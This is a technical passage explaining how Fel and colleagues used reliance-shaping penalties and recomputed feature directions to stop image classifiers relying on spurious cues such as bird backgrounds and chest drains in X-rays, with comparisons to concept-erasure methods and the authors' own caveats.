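This kind of tie arises when bird and background always match. Fel and colleagues trained on 2,066 birds, all on the expected background, and tested on 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. They estimated $v$ from the 64 birds shown on both backgrounds.

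Training the whole network with the penalty applied to its final representation gave worst-group accuracy between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty, compared with 51.6% for ordinary training. Applying the penalty at an intermediate layer gave 85.9% to 93.8%, with the shuffle form doing best.

The paired images provide information that the labels lack, because the two images in each pair differ only in the background behind the bird. The pairs do not need bird labels. Other methods also use pairs. *GRIT* (2025) estimates a subspace from the differences within pairs and projects it out before fitting a classifier. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) compares how much each entry of the representation contributes to the class scores for the two images, and corrects the training gradient where the contributions differ.

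With a frozen encoder, the penalties did not clearly improve accuracy over deletion. With a linear readout, every form of the penalty brought the worst group to more than 95%, and with a nonlinear readout the figure was still over 94%. Projecting out the direction, LEACE and INLP did about as well. This is expected for a linear readout, because projecting out $v$ and penalising it strongly enough both leave only scoring functions that ignore $v$. Unlike deletion, the penalty leaves the background in the representation, where another readout could use it.

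Fel and colleagues also showed that the same procedure can train a readout to rely on either of two features. Photographs of chainsaws often include wood. Using a frozen image model, they trained one readout to rely on the saw and another to rely on the wood. Masking the saw lowered the first readout's score by about 63%, and masking the wood lowered the second's by about 75%. Neither score fell much when they masked the other region. Someone therefore has to decide which feature is relevant before reliance shaping can enforce that decision.

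### Why the direction has to be recomputed

If the encoder can change, it can start to represent the background along another direction, which the penalty does not cover. Making the readout ignore the original background direction is therefore not enough.

Fel and colleagues analyse this in a model with a linear encoder $W$, a fixed projection $P$ that deletes the original direction, and a linear readout $w$. The prediction is $\hat y=\langle w,PWx\rangle$. If $\delta=\hat y-y$ is the error and $x_s$ is the spurious input, gradient descent changes the column of $W$ that encodes $x_s$ at the rate

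$$\dot W_s=-(Pw)\,\mathbb E[\delta x_s].$$

As long as the error is correlated with the spurious input, the encoder keeps adding that input along $Pw$, the direction the readout uses.

For example, suppose the bird input $x_c$ and the background input $x_s$ are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the best predictor of the training target is $0.6x_c+0.4x_s$. The encoder initially stores the bird in the first coordinate and the background in the second. We delete the second coordinate and refit the readout, which then has weight 0.6 on the first. The error is $-0.4x_s$, so its average product with $x_s$ is $-0.4$. A gradient step on the encoder with learning rate 0.1 adds $0.1\times0.6\times0.4=0.024$ times the background to the first coordinate. Further steps add more background until that coordinate contains two thirds as much background as bird. The classifier then fits the training data as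 well as it did before the deletion and relies on the background just as much.

The same thing happened in the bird classifier. When Fel and colleagues kept the penalty on the original direction, worst-group accuracy rose, but the difference between the water and land representations moved away from that direction. Recomputing the direction from the same 64 pairs keeps the penalty on the classifier's current representation of the background. With an update every 50 training steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With an update every 5,000 steps, the classifier began to rely on the background again between updates. How often to recompute the direction depends mainly on the learning rate and on how much the classifier could still reduce its training loss by using the background.

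Recomputing the direction and deleting the new one outright can remove the core feature, because the background returns along the direction that also carries that feature. In the two-coordinate example, deleting the first coordinate as well would remove the bird. Fel and colleagues saw this in a single run of a small network trained on artificial data. When they updated the projection every 20 to 100 steps, accuracy fell to about 50% right after an update, although 65.2% was possible without the unwanted feature.

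A network can satisfy the penalty by no longer using the background or by no longer encoding it. The gradient form mostly acts on the readout. If the later layers only multiply by weights and replace negative numbers with zero, a small change in the representation usually leaves the slope unchanged, so this penalty gives the encoder almost no training signal. The deletion form also depends on the coordinate $\langle z,v\rangle$, which the encoder can shrink. Fel and colleagues observed both outcomes. With the gradient penalty, the average representations for water and land stayed apart. With a penalty on the slope multiplied by the coordinate, they merged within each type of bird. Both penalties made the classifier robust to the background, but only the second made the background hard to decode.

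A nonlinear probe could still detect the background after linear erasure at an intermediate layer. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of linear methods. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) propose a method that also protects against nonlinear predictors in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. They find that removing more of the unwanted property makes the representation less useful for the target, though the loss is smaller for more capable models whose representations better separate the property from the target.

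### Chest X-rays

Fel and colleagues also tried using reliance shaping to detect a collapsed lung without relying on the chest drain used to treat it. Their training set contained 1,152 radiographs, half with both the disease and a drain and half with neither. They froze the encoder and trained a linear readout.

Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. The penalties and the deletion methods all closed most of this gap when they used a drain direction estimated from 600 radiographs labelled for both disease and drain.

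They then tried to find the direction without giving the method any drain labels:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the encoder's representations and kept the 120 features that best separated patients with and without the disease.
2. A language model looked at the image regions where each feature was most active and rated how likely the feature was to be a spurious cue.
3. Within each disease class, they compared the images in which the features rated most spurious were strongly active with those in which they were weakly active.
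4. They penalised the average difference, or a subspace of up to several dimensions around it.

Eight-dimensional subspaces worked better than single directions, perhaps because drains vary in position and angle. In several cases performance matched or exceeded that from training on balanced data. The method also worked when the instructions to the language model did not mention drains. It then picked out electrodes, printed text and image borders as well as drains.

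These results are promising but imprecise. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. Even the balanced classifier was only slightly better than guessing in its worst group. Fel and colleagues also chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires drain labels.

The search for the direction also depended partly on drain labels. In the third step, the researchers used the same 600 radiographs as before, which they had selected to include equal numbers of patients with and without a drain in each disease class. Comparing patients within a class in the original training set could not have revealed the difference a drain makes, because every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did.
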